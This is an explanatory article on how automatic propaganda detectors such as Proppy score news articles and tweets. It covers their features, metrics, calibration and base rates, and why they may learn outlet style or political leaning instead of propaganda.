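# Automatic Propaganda Scoring of News Articles and Tweets: How Classifiers Assign Scores and Where They Err

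## What is a propaganda score supposed to measure?

Propaganda detection is a branch of natural language processing, which builds software for working with human language. A propaganda detector assigns a text, such as a news article or a tweet, either a label ("propaganda" or "not propaganda") or a propaganda score, usually between 0 and 1, meant to measure how propagandistic the text is. Work on these detectors grew after 2016, when the Brexit referendum and the US presidential election made online manipulation a widespread concern. Developers wanted to warn readers and help journalists. Researchers have since averaged the scores over many texts to compare outlets, forums and groups of users.

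Proppy, an early system, collected the day's news, grouped the articles by event and sorted each group into five bins by score. *Proppy* (Barrón-Cedeño, Jaradat and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with three articles on Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin's July 2018 meeting in Helsinki. The Sky News and HuffPost articles scored 0.282 and 0.323 and went into the second bin. A Fox News opinion column on the aftermath scored 0.95 and went into the fifth, the bin for the strongest propagandistic intent.

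The column differs from the other two articles in outlet, genre and sympathies, and three articles are too few to tell which of these differences explains the gap in scores. The Sky News piece was hardly neutral either. Judging by its web address, its headline said Trump's "semantic gymnastics" had deepened the damage. Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues don't report a human judgment of any of the three, so the example can't show whether the score of 0.95 was right.

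Even the unit of the score is unclear. In one place they define it as the "estimated likelihood" that a text contains propagandistic mechanisms, and in another as a sign of "to what extent" the text might have a propagandistic intent. Under the first definition, a score of 0.95 means that the column almost certainly contains some propaganda, perhaps only a single sentence. Under the second, it means that the column is heavily propagandistic. A program that learns from examples marked yes or no can at best estimate the likelihood.

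### The definition and the seven devices

Most builders of propaganda detectors start from a 1938 definition by the Institute for Propaganda Analysis, an American organization. Under this definition, an opinion that individuals or groups express, or an action they take, is propaganda if it is "deliberately designed to influence" what others think or do, with "predetermined ends" in view. *A Survey on Computational Propaganda Detection* (Da San Martino, Cresci and colleagues, 2020) credits Bolsover and Howard (2017) with identifying the definition's two key elements: someone tries to influence opinion, and does so on purpose.

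The Institute for Propaganda Analysis' *How to Detect Propaganda* (1937) had already listed seven devices for the public to look out for. The essay was unsigned, but Sproule (2001) traced it to Miller in *Authorship and Origins of the Seven Propaganda Devices*.

- Name calling gives a person or an idea a bad name, so that the audience rejects it without looking at the evidence. Al Smith did this to Roosevelt when he said that there could be only one capital, Washington or Moscow.
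- Glittering generalities do the reverse with words of virtue, such as "freedom" or "the right to work".
- Transfer borrows the prestige of something that people revere. A cartoonist draws Uncle Sam disapproving of a budget for unemployment relief.
- A testimonial has some person or group vouch for a product or a policy, as in cigarette advertisements.
- Plain folks is the politician's device of seeming ordinary, for instance by raiding the kitchen cupboard for apple pie in front of the newspapermen.
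- Card stacking covers exaggeration, omission, distraction and outright lies.
- Band wagon tells people that everybody else is already doing it.

Miller took many of his examples from American elections, labour disputes and advertising, and told readers that they would find more in the day's newspaper "almost immediately". Some contemporaries thought the problem was that examples were so easy to find. Sproule records complaints that the categories overlapped and did not separate good propaganda from bad. The columnist Max Lerner argued that the Institute's work bred a "universal skepticism" that helped Hitler. The Institute answered that once citizens had spotted a device, they had to judge the propaganda's ends separately. A program that only detects devices does not judge those ends.

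### What a single text cannot show

Whether a text is propaganda depends largely on its author's intent, which the text may not reveal. An author who argues one side may be unaware of her bias or may be carrying out a plan to persuade, and she could write the same article either way. Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues count only the planned article as propaganda. Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and Nakov (2019), in *Findings of the NLP4IF-2019 Shared Task on Fine-Grained Propaganda Detection*, concede that "proving intent is not easy" and look for rhetorical techniques instead. *PropaInsight* (2024) keeps intent in the task and requires a written explanation of the article's underlying goal. But that explanation is based on the article, so identical articles by a sincere author and a hired one would get the same explanation.

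Coordination also can't be seen in a single post. If four hundred accounts post near-identical praise of a minister within an hour, each post looks like ordinary praise when read alone. In their survey, Da San Martino and colleagues therefore leave the task of identifying the intent behind a campaign to network analysis, which compares the behaviour and connections of many accounts.

Omitted facts cannot be detected from an article's words alone. In January 2018 the website Personal Liberty wrote that Senator Manchin had stood when Trump entered for the State of the Union speech, a courtesy in which his fellow Democrats "declined to participate". Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues class this as card stacking because pictures show that Manchin was not the only Democrat standing, which a reader could not know from the article. The Institute had called card stacking the "hardest to detect" of the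 seven devices for much the same reason. Proppy's developers considered only propaganda that is visible within the document.

### Falsehood, bias and persuasion

The 2020 survey distinguishes propaganda from disinformation, which is false and meant to harm. Propaganda can use true claims and serve harmless or even good ends, as in the survey's example of Greta Thunberg's 2019 speech at the United Nations. A fact-checker therefore cannot replace a propaganda detector, because an article can be accurate in every sentence and still be a planned attempt to steer its readers.

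Political bias also differs from propaganda, because it needs no plan. Every article has some, and its author may not notice. Everyday usage doesn't clearly separate the two, and *Microtargeted propaganda by foreign actors* (2025) calls propaganda a "slippery term" that often means no more than bias. If the people who label texts use the word that loosely, a detector will learn to find bias and report it as propaganda.

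The boundary with persuasion in general is harder to draw. Taken literally, the Institute's definition covers newspaper editorials, election leaflets and toothpaste advertisements, all of which deliberately try to change minds for a predetermined end. Later authors narrow it. *Unmasking Propaganda* (2026) places propaganda "far beyond mere persuasion" and distinguishes it by its control of information, including what the propagandist plays down or leaves out. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) uses a definition that requires a "deliberate, systematic attempt" to manipulate. Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues add that propaganda works best when readers do not notice it.

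Under any of these narrower definitions, an honest opinion column might not count as propaganda, but deciding that requires information the text doesn't contain: what the author suppressed, whether the column is part of a campaign, and whether readers know they are reading an argument. The Fox News column appeared in the site's opinion section, where readers expect argument. Under the Institute's definition, both it and the Sky News piece are probably propaganda. Under the narrower definitions, the Fox News column may be partisan opinion, meaning text that openly argues for or against a party, politician or cause. The gap between 0.3 and 0.95 doesn't show whether the column is propaganda or partisan opinion.

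### What detectors predict instead

No program can tell from a text alone whether it meets the definition of propaganda, so developers substitute something they can label. Three substitutes are common, and a score means something different under each.

Proppy's score measures how closely an article resembles those from outlets with a reputation for propaganda. Its builders took ten outlets that volunteers at the website Media Bias/Fact Check had listed as propagandistic and labeled every article from them as propaganda. They labeled every article from 94 other outlets as not propaganda. Labeling by outlet saves work because nobody has to read the articles. The Fox News column's score of 0.95 means that, by Proppy's measures, its prose resembled that of the ten outlets, which do not include Fox News.

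An outlet's reputation is a poor guide to whether a single text is propaganda, though. Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *SWARM*, asked trained coders to judge whether 2,183 search results in nine languages supported Russian propaganda narratives, then tried to predict their judgements from a blocklist of propaganda websites. The blocklist caught 35% of the documents that supported a narrative, and more than half of what it flagged did not support one. It missed, for example, a commentary in the German daily *taz* which argued that sanctions on Russia had come back on Europe like a "boomerang".

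Other detectors look for propaganda techniques, which are named rhetorical devices from a longer list descended from Miller's seven. Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles*, paid professional annotators to mark the exact span of words in which each technique occurs. They left out card stacking because checking it requires outside sources. In the 2019 shared task, a competition on an enlarged version of these data, a sentence counted as propaganda if it contained at least one marked span. A high score here means that the text contains one of the listed rhetorical devices. One of these is doubt, illustrated by a candidate asking of an opponent, "Is he ready to be the Mayor?", which few voters would call propaganda. *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection* (2025) likewise describes texts that use propaganda's rhetoric without any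 clear intent to manipulate.

The remaining substitute is a reader's judgment. For *HQP*, Maarouf, Bär and colleagues (2023) had online workers label 30,000 English tweets about the war in Ukraine. The workers saw the Institute's definition but were instructed to count only propaganda in favour of the Russian government. They therefore labelled a tweet calling NATO "a criminal enterprise" as propaganda, but not one in capital letters calling on the world to stop Putin and close the sky over Ukraine, although both try to sway opinion. This choice makes sense for a tool meant to counter Russian campaigns, but a low score from such a tool doesn't show that a tweet is neutral.

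Readers' politics also affect what they judge to be propaganda. In preliminary trials for their 2019 corpus, Da San Martino and colleagues found that the average annotator was unlikely to call a text propaganda when she agreed with it.

The substitutes disagree on some texts. A football report on a disreputable site is propaganda only by its outlet label. A fiery campaign speech printed in full by a respected paper contains many propaganda techniques. A sober, accurate and carefully one-sided article that a ministry has planted in the same paper fits the Institute's definition better than the report or the speech, yet all three kinds of detector could easily fail to flag it.

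### Marking a detector right or wrong

A detector learns from training data, a collection of labeled texts. To test it, researchers run it on other texts and compare its output with the gold labels, the human labels they treat as correct. They also pick a threshold, the score above which the detector flags a text. Proppy would flag one of the three Helsinki articles at a threshold of 0.5 and two at 0.3.

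Suppose a detector scores 100 texts, 20 of which are propaganda according to the gold labels. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Gold label: propaganda | Gold label: not propaganda | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (score above 0.5) | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are propaganda, here 15 of 25, or 60%. Recall is the share of the propaganda that the detector flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%. A higher threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or 0.67, which is closer to the lower figure than an ordinary average would be. The false positive rate is the share of texts that are not propaganda but that the detector flags anyway, here 10 of 80, or 12.5%.

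Accuracy, the share of all texts that the detector gets right, is 85% in the table, but a program that never flags anything would get 80%. The same thing happens with real data. One classifier that Tonneau and colleagues tested was right on 85% of documents, compared with 82% for flagging nothing, and it found only 44% of the documents that supported a propaganda narrative.

AUC needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen propaganda text scores higher than a randomly chosen non-propaganda text, so 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is a perfect ranking. AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If the gold labels marked the Fox News column as propaganda and the other two articles as not propaganda, Proppy's AUC on the three would be 100%, and it would still be 100% if the column had scored 0.33. A high AUC therefore does not guarantee that the distance between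 two scores is meaningful, which matters to anyone who wants to average them.

The base rate is the true share of propaganda in the texts, which is 20% in the table. If it falls to 4% and the detector keeps the same recall and false positive rate, then in every 100 texts it finds 3 of the 4 that are propaganda and wrongly flags 12 of the other 96, so precision drops from 60% to 20%. The base rate depends heavily on which texts are collected. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook*, a study of a platform where AI agents write the posts, reports that political propaganda makes up 1% of all posts but 42% of political content.

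Test collections usually contain a much higher share of propaganda than the places where people would use the detector. Maarouf and colleagues searched for likely cases, so 15% of the tweets in their collection are propaganda; on social media at large, they estimate the share at well below 0.1%. Their best model reached an AUC of 92%, with precision of 69% and recall of 71%, which implies a false positive rate of just under 6%. Among 100,000 tweets of which 100 are propaganda, a detector with those rates would find 71 and wrongly flag about 5,800 others. This overstates the number of false flags to expect in practice, since the non-propaganda tweets in the collection were about the war and hard to tell apart from propaganda, and tweets about cooking should cause fewer mistakes. But even with a false positive rate ten times lower, only about one flag in nine would be correct.

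## How does a detector turn a news article into a number?

Proppy is a good example because its developers published its training data, features and code, and other researchers have reused them. To build it, the developers collected labeled articles, turned each article into a list of numbers called features, and had a program learn how much weight to give each feature. To score a new article, Proppy computes the same features and combines them using the learned weights.

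### The training articles

Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues built their collection, QProp, by using GDELT, a database of world news, to find articles their 104 outlets had published between October 2017 and December 2018. They labeled each of the 51,294 articles according to its outlet. Of these, 5,737 came from the ten outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check lists as propagandistic, and 45,557 came from the other 94, which range politically from left to right.

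Two of the ten outlets, Freedom Outpost and FrontPage Magazine, supplied 2,897 articles, about half of the propaganda class, while Clash Daily supplied 12. The program therefore learns what counts as "propaganda" largely from the prose of a few websites.

Proppy's developers trained it on 35,993 articles, held out 10,162 for testing, and used the rest for development. They split each outlet's articles among the three sets in the same proportions, so Proppy's main test uses new articles from outlets that were also in the training data. This is easier than judging articles from an outlet that wasn't.

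### Six families of features

The features pick up language like the complaint about "just how stupid and petty things have become in Washington" in the Personal Liberty article about Senator Manchin.

Word n-grams are sequences of one to three words, such as "stupid", "stupid and" and "stupid and petty". Each gets a value called tf-idf, which rises with the number of times the sequence occurs in the article and falls with the number of articles in the collection that contain it. "Stupid and petty" would therefore get a higher value than a more common phrase like "in Washington". Word n-grams mostly capture subject matter. If the ten outlets write about Nancy Pelosi more than the others do, her name alone will raise an article's score.

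Character 3-grams are sequences of three characters, which can include spaces and punctuation. The word "petty" contains "pet", "ett" and "tty". These fragments capture prefixes, word endings and punctuation habits. Researchers had already used them to work out who wrote an anonymous text.

Lexicon counts record how many of an article's words appear in each of 18 word lists. The lists include swear words ("dumb"), superlatives ("worst") and hedges ("perhaps"). Rashkin and colleagues had earlier found that swear words and negations were more common in propaganda, satire and hoaxes than in trustworthy news.

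Vocabulary richness covers five measures of how varied the wording is. The simplest is the type–token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number. "The cat saw the dog" has four different words out of five, so its ratio is 0.8. Two more measures count the words that occur exactly once (here three) and exactly twice (here one). The other two, Honoré's R and Yule's K, combine such counts. Yule's K, which rises with repetition, is 10,000 × (S − N) / N², where N is the total number of words and S is the sum of the squared counts of each different word. For the cat sentence, S is 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 7, so K is 10,000 × 2 / 25, or 800.

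Readability formulas estimate how much schooling a reader needs. The Gunning fog index is 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables). An article with 20 words per sentence and 10% such words gets 0.4 × 30, or 12 years of education. Proppy also uses two formulas by Flesch. The Proppy paper misprints one of them, the Flesch–Kincaid grade level. The correct formula is 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59.

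The last family, NELA, is a ready-made package of 130 measures that Horne, Khedr and Adalı assembled from the literature. The measures cover the share of each part of speech, positive and negative emotion, subjectivity, and words related to moral values. Some overlap with measures in the other families.

### From features to a score

Proppy combines the features with a maximum entropy classifier, which is another name for logistic regression. It multiplies each feature x by a weight w, adds the products to a constant b, and squeezes the sum z into the range from 0 to 1:

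z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the weights to give high scores to articles from the ten outlets and low scores to the rest. A penalty on large weights, called L2 regularization, helps prevent the program from relying too heavily on any one quirk of the training articles.

The real model has a weight for every n-gram, so nobody could compute its scores by hand. The table shows the calculation for four features, using only invented numbers.

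| Feature | Value in the article | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swear words | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Superlatives | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Hedges | 4 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| The 3-gram "!!!" (tf-idf) | 0.05 | 18 | 0.9 |
| Constant b | | | −2.1 |
| Sum z | | | 0.4 |

The score is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.4)), or 0.60. An article with zero for all four features would have z = −2.1 and a score of 0.11, which is about the share of propaganda in QProp.

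One more swear word would raise z by 0.6 and the score from 0.60 to 0.73. If the article already scored 0.95, the same word would add only about 0.02, so the effect of a change in wording depends on the score the article already has.

Length also affects the score because the lexicon features, as the paper describes them, are total counts, not rates. If the invented article were twice as long, with the same rate of lexicon words and the same tf-idf value, its first three products would double, z would be 2.0, and the score would rise from 0.60 to 0.88. In QProp, propaganda articles average 1,084 tokens (words and punctuation marks), compared with 620 for the others. The two groups overlap widely, but a classifier whose features grow with length can use this difference to help tell them apart. An essay in a respectable magazine may therefore score higher than a news brief partly because it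 is longer.

### Which features work

Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each family and tested it on the 10,162 articles. F1 is in percent.

| Features | F1 |
|---|---|
| Character 3-grams | 82.13 |
| Word n-grams | 75.55 |
| NELA | 50.98 |
| Lexicon counts | 44.87 |
| Vocabulary richness | 29.72 |
| Readability | 21.50 |
| All except word n-grams and readability | 82.89 |
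| All except readability | 79.50 |

A program that flagged every article would have an F1 of 20.2 on this test, so readability alone achieves very little. The character fragments account for nearly all of the performance. Adding lexicons, vocabulary richness and NELA to them gains less than one point, which is not statistically significant, and adding word n-grams as well lowers the score. Oddly, readability and NELA together reach 76.83, although neither exceeds 51 alone, and the paper doesn't explain why.

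The developers conclude that style matters more than topic. However, when the test articles come from outlets in the training data, a classifier could reach an F1 of 82 by recognizing either the style of propaganda or the style of a particular outlet, such as FrontPage Magazine.

### What a score of 0.6 means

Proppy's developers consider the first two of the five bins nearly free of propaganda and the last two propagandistic, and they give the middle bin neither label. Zhang, Da San Martino and colleagues (2019), in *Tanbih*, put the same kind of classifier into a news aggregator and named the score bands. A score below 0.2 is "very unlikely" to be propaganda, 0.2 to 0.4 is "unlikely", 0.4 to 0.6 is "somehow", 0.6 to 0.8 is "likely", and 0.8 or more is "very likely". Tanbih also had a profile page for each outlet that showed how its articles were distributed. According to its page, CNN published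 mostly non-propagandistic articles.

Most of Tanbih's names refer to likelihood, which is all that a classifier trained on yes-or-no labels can estimate. Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues sensibly wanted Proppy's bins to show levels of propaganda instead, because propaganda rarely makes up a whole article. But a score of 0.6 doesn't measure how much of an article is propaganda, just as a 60% chance of rain doesn't mean it will rain for 60% of the day. An article with one extremely slanted paragraph and nine neutral ones might score above or below an article that is mildly slanted throughout, depending on the classifier's weights.

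A score can be read as the chance that an article is propaganda only if the detector is calibrated. In a calibrated detector, about 60% of the articles scored around 0.6 are propaganda, and likewise for every other score. Researchers check this by grouping test articles by score and counting the propaganda in each group. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) defines the strictest version of calibration, in which the estimated probability of each label equals the true probability for every text. Proppy's developers measured F1 and accuracy, neither of which can reveal poor calibration. With a threshold of 0.5, both would stay the same if every score above 0.5 became 0.99.

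A detector that is calibrated on its training data can lose its calibration when the base rate changes. Bayes' rule shows by how much. It is easiest to work with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not:

odds that the article is propaganda = base-rate odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the article's features are in propaganda than in other articles. A score of 0.6 means odds of 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. In QProp the base-rate odds are 5,737 / 45,557, or 0.126, so the likelihood ratio must be 1.5 / 0.126, or about 12.

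Now suppose someone runs the detector on a news feed in which 1% of articles are propaganda. The base-rate odds are 1 / 99, so the odds for this article fall to about 0.12, and its probability of being propaganda is 11%. In a collection that is half propaganda, the same article with the same score of 0.6 would have a 92% probability.

If the new base rate is known, a simple correction is to shift every article's log odds, the z in the formula above, by the same amount. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) gives the derivation. For the 1% feed, one subtracts 2.5. The shift leaves AUC unchanged (*Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers*, 2025), so a detector can have an excellent AUC and still report probabilities of propaganda that are several times too high.

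Subtracting a constant works only if nothing but the base rate has changed. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) gives the example of a disease that is more common in one place than in another but has the same symptoms in both. A new news feed usually brings new outlets, subjects and house styles. These change the text itself, the equivalent of the symptoms, and subtracting a constant can't correct for that.

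A score's meaning also depends on the labels used to calibrate the detector. With outlet labels, a perfectly calibrated 0.6 means a 60% chance that the article comes from a listed outlet. For *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) had people read 500 QProp articles, 250 with each label. The readers agreed that 135 were propaganda and 346 were not, and the researchers dropped the other 19. Even if all 135 and all 19 came from listed outlets, at least 96 of the 250 articles labeled propaganda (38%) were not propaganda in the readers' judgment.

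### From hand-made features to transformers

From about 2019, developers increasingly used transformers, which learn features from text, instead of choosing the features themselves. A transformer is a neural network first trained on large amounts of unlabeled text, for instance by predicting hidden words. It represents each piece of a text as a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words, so "petty" gets different numbers in "petty cash" and "petty politicians". To make a detector, developers add a small output layer and continue training on labeled articles, which is called fine-tuning. The output usually passes through a function like Proppy's, so it is still an estimated probability that needs calibration. But the features no longer have names, so developers can't list the ones behind a score, such as swear words or superlatives.

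Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues had already tried ELMo, an earlier kind of neural text representation. Using only the headline, it reached an F1 of 66.71, higher than the NELA features reached using the whole article.

Many transformers process only the beginning of a long text. Tonneau and colleagues fine-tuned models that process only the first 512 tokens, which is less than half of an average propaganda article in QProp. A column that opens calmly and ends in a rant could get a low score just because the rant is cut off.

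Some of the very high scores now reported are less impressive than they look. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) reports a micro-averaged F1 of 0.92 on Proppy's data for DistilRoBERTa, a small transformer fine-tuned on those data. Llama-3.3-70B, a large language model that received only instructions, scored 0.82. For a yes-or-no label, micro-averaged F1 normally equals accuracy, so if the test articles had QProp's mix of labels, a program that flagged nothing would score 0.89. DistilRoBERTa's score fell to 0.71 and 0.62 on two other collections.

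Jose and colleagues fine-tuned a larger model, RoBERTa-large, and report an F1 of 0.98. They combined their hand-checked QProp articles with a second corpus, in which annotators had marked propaganda techniques. The second corpus supplied 350 of the 485 propaganda articles, and QProp supplied 346 of the 359 others. A program that only recognized which corpus an article came from would therefore reach an F1 of about 0.83. The detector does seem to have learned more than that, because its labels matched those of individual human annotators in 93% to 99% of cases on 200 articles written by Llama 3.1. But these articles may be easier to classify than real news, since they were machine-written and the prompt for some specified an extreme viewpoint and a passionate tone.

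In *Reliable News or Propagandist News?*, Faye, Icard and colleagues (2026) separated propaganda sites from mainstream newspapers with 99.7% accuracy using a RoBERTa model and 98.5% using a simple tf-idf model. They suspected that neither model would do so well on other data, so they built a replacement that describes an article by 300 numbers that summarize its vocabulary and 35 that people can interpret: its genre, its topic and how often it uses each of 23 persuasion techniques. A small neural network turns these numbers into a score between 0 and 1, with a threshold of 0.5.

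This score looks just like Proppy's but means something different, because Faye and colleagues trained their network on equal amounts of propaganda and other news. If both detectors were calibrated to their training mix, a 0.6 from Proppy would reflect a likelihood ratio of about 12, and a 0.6 from the newer system a ratio of only 1.5. On a feed with QProp's base rate, the newer system's 0.6 would correspond to about a 16% probability of propaganda. Comparing raw scores from two detectors therefore requires knowing what share of each one's training data was propaganda.

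Hand-made features are also still used to describe propaganda. Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026), in *Propaganda Forensics*, compared 2,646 French articles from a pro-Russian influence campaign with 2,385 from the mainstream press. On average, 11% of the sentences in a campaign article contained a quotation, against 32% in a press article. A likely explanation is an instruction not to mention other media, found in a checklist that a language model left in one campaign article it had written.

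Several systems from 2026 give reasons along with a verdict. *Propasafe-Hybrid* (Kimmeth, Roy and Sharma, 2026) uses a fine-tuned transformer to pick out suspicious sentences and passes only those to a large language model, which names the technique and explains the choice. This costs less than sending the language model the whole article. *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* (Afroz, Vardhan and Akhtar, 2026) has the model write its reasoning before it marks any text, so that the explanation can influence the answer.

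Some systems no longer give an article a graded score. The language models that Tonneau and colleagues tested output yes or no. The propaganda module that Eldifrawi and colleagues built labels each article "neutral" or "propaganda", and their program then calculates the share of an outlet's articles with each label, giving recent years more weight. In such a system, an outlet's score of 0.6 means that 60% of its articles, after weighting, were labeled propaganda. An average Proppy score of 0.6 could instead come from an outlet whose articles all score close to 0.6.

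## Does the detector recognise propaganda or the outlet that published it?

A classifier trained on outlet labels can succeed by recognising outlets, which is often easier than recognising propaganda. Outlets have house styles, favourite subjects and regular columnists. The text downloaded from their web pages also contains leftover material such as photo credits, links to other stories and appeals to subscribe.

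Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined how much such cues can help a classifier on a popular fake news collection, whose labels work much like those of propaganda collections. All 21,417 real articles come from Reuters, and the 23,481 fake ones come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. A simple word-based classifier reached an F1 of 99.4%. When Verma removed duplicates and the word "Reuters", which had appeared in 99% of the real articles, F1 fell only to 98.1%. It was still 92.6% without the 1,000 words with the largest weights.

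Words such as "said" and the names of weekdays, which are common in Reuters reports, pointed to a real article, while "Featured image" and "Getty images" pointed to a fake one. These terms reflect how a newsroom writes and formats its pages, not whether a story is true. Deleting them achieves little because thousands of weaker clues remain.

*Exposing propaganda* (Faye, Icard et al., 2024) found similar cues when comparing French articles from pro-Russian propaganda sites with articles from the national press. Weekday names were again more common in the mainstream articles. So was "lire" ("read"), perhaps because newspapers insert links to other stories. The propaganda sites more often spelled Ukraine's capital "Kiev", while the newspapers more often used "Kyiv". A detector that relied on the spelling would miss a propagandist who switched to "Kyiv".

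### Tests on unseen outlets

One check is to test a detector on outlets that were not in its training data. Rashkin and colleagues did this in 2017 with articles labelled by outlet as trusted news, satire, hoax or propaganda. Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues repeated the experiment. With word n-grams, macro F1 (the average of the four classes' F1 scores) was 94.46% on outlets in the training data and 69.18% on unseen ones. With character 3-grams, it fell further, from 97.15% to 63.98%. But the collection has only two propaganda outlets, Natural News and Activist Report, so testing on an unseen one leaves only one for training.

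QProp has ten propaganda outlets, which allowed a larger experiment. Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues split the outlets into a training half and a test half, each with five propaganda outlets and 47 others. They trained classifiers on every combination of one to five propaganda outlets from the training half, adding enough non-propaganda articles to keep QProp's usual mix. They then tested each classifier on the whole test half. The table gives the average F1 in percent.

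| Propaganda outlets in training | Word n-grams | Character 3-grams | NELA | All features except word n-grams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.78 | 35.01 | 38.91 | 35.89 |
| 2 | 11.36 | 50.20 | 44.71 | 52.01 |
| 3 | 23.24 | 57.73 | 45.93 | 59.48 |
| 4 | 34.83 | 62.04 | 46.60 | 63.51 |
| 5 | 44.75 | 64.45 | 47.01 | 65.61 |

A program that flagged every article would get an F1 of 20.5%. A classifier trained on word n-grams from a single outlet gets only 2.78% because it flags almost nothing, so it finds only a few of every hundred propaganda articles. Character fragments work much better on new outlets, which supports the developers' view that style matters more than topic. But the results on Rashkin's four classes suggest the opposite, so I wouldn't treat the ranking as settled.

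On familiar outlets, the results were 82.13% for character 3-grams and 75.55% for word n-grams. Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues warn against attributing the whole difference between these results and the bottom row to outlet recognition, because both the training and the test articles are different. The classifiers in the bottom row learned from 2,802 propaganda articles instead of 4,021, and the new test articles may be harder for unrelated reasons. The rise from one outlet to five is also partly due to more training data, since each extra outlet adds about 560 propaganda articles on average.

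F1 can also fall even when the detector still ranks propaganda above ordinary news. Propaganda from a new outlet might score 0.4, which is below the usual threshold but higher than nearly all ordinary news. The developers did not report AUC, which would show whether the ranking held up. In Verma's collection, much of the ranking did hold up. F1 fell from 99.1% to 80.7% when the test articles covered new topics, but it was 94.3% once Verma restored the original base rate.

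The test outlets may not have been entirely new either. The Proppy paper doesn't list the outlets in each half, but only one way of dividing the ten outlets gives the reported totals of 2,802 and 2,935 propaganda articles.

| Outlet | Articles | Half |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom Outpost | 1,638 | Test |
| FrontPage Magazine | 1,259 | Training |
| LewRockwell.com | 821 | Training |
| SHTFplan | 778 | Test |
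| VDARE | 468 | Training |
| Personal Liberty | 434 | Test |
| The Remnant | 139 | Training |
| The Washington Standard | 115 | Training |
| Breaking911 | 73 | Test |
| Clash Daily | 12 | Test |

Freedom Outpost supplied 56% of the propaganda in the test half. Its editor-in-chief also owned the Washington Standard, according to Media Bias Fact Check's *Freedom Outpost* (2016), and the Washington Standard was in the training half. If the two sites shared writers or reprinted each other's articles, some test articles may have resembled or repeated training articles. The effect is probably small, since the Washington Standard supplied only 4% of the propaganda used for training.

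### Ten outlets on one side of politics

None of the ten outlets is left-wing. AllSides rates FrontPage Magazine, the second largest, "Right" (*FrontPage Magazine*), and Ad Fontes Media rates it "Hyper-Partisan Right" (*FrontPage Mag Bias and Reliability*). VDARE is known for opposing immigration, LewRockwell.com is libertarian, and The Remnant is a traditionalist Catholic newspaper. Personal Liberty published the article that mocked Democrats for staying seated during Trump's speech.

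Media Bias/Fact Check's criteria may have contributed to this. The outlets it calls propagandistic are part of a longer list of questionable sources. Media Bias Fact Check's *Freedom First Network* explains that an outlet can be "questionable" because of extreme bias, promotion of propaganda or several other faults. The propaganda class therefore comes from a list that an outlet can be put on for being partisan.

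In an invented example, the phrase "radical left" appears in 5% of articles from the ten outlets and 0.5% of the rest, so its presence multiplies the odds of a propaganda label by ten. QProp's base-rate odds of 0.126 become 1.26, a probability of 56%. In the same example, "corporate greed" appears in 0.2% of articles from the ten and 0.8% of the rest, so it divides the base-rate odds by four, giving a probability of 3%. A classifier trained on these articles would raise the score of an honest conservative columnist who wrote about the radical left and lower the score of a left-wing propagandist who wrote about corporate greed.

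The other 94 outlets reduce the effect somewhat, because they include conservative articles labeled as not propaganda. But the training data contains no left-wing propaganda. The unseen-outlet experiment can't reveal the problem, because the five test outlets aren't left-wing either. A classifier that had learned to recognize a certain kind of right-wing commentary would do well in that experiment.

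Some evidence suggests that the balance of left-wing and right-wing outlets in the training data matters less than one would expect. Potthast and colleagues, cited by Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues, found that extreme left-wing and right-wing articles are very similar in style, so a detector that relies on style might catch propaganda from a side missing from its training data. In *Using Publisher Partisanship for Partisan News Detection*, Yeh (2019) varied the proportions of left-wing and right-wing outlets among the partisan ones used for training and found no visible difference in F1 on articles that people had labeled.

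I don't find Yeh's result very reassuring. The classifiers in the thesis flagged most articles, and their F1 of about 60% to 63% was not far above the 54% that a program would get by flagging everything. Classifiers like that may not respond much to any change in their training data. An overall F1 also doesn't show whether the false flags fall mainly on one political side. A better test would be to train a detector on right-wing propaganda and measure its errors on left-wing propaganda and left-wing opinion separately, but QProp has no left-wing propaganda.

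### Propaganda features and partisan news

Entrants in a related 2019 competition had to detect hyperpartisan news, meaning articles that show "blind, prejudiced, or unreasoning allegiance" to a party, cause or person. Saleh, Baly and colleagues (2019), in *Team QCRI-MIT at SemEval-2019 Task 4*, entered a system based on Proppy's features. They reasoned that propaganda and hyperpartisanship were "two sides of the same coin".

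The detector was trained on 600,000 articles labelled according to their outlet, and its settings were chosen using 645 articles labelled by people. On the competition's test data, it classified 72.9% of the articles labelled by people correctly, ranking 20th of 42 teams, while the winner scored 82.2%. On the test articles labelled by outlet, the detector was right 60.8% of the time.

This result is weaker evidence about propaganda than the team's reasoning suggests. The submitted system used only word n-grams and character 3-grams, which are not specific to propaganda. The team also trained new weights on hyperpartisan labels instead of applying Proppy's own scores to partisan articles. The entry shows that the same kind of features can separate partisan from less partisan news. It does not show that propaganda and hyperpartisan news are the same, or how often Proppy would flag an honest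 partisan article.

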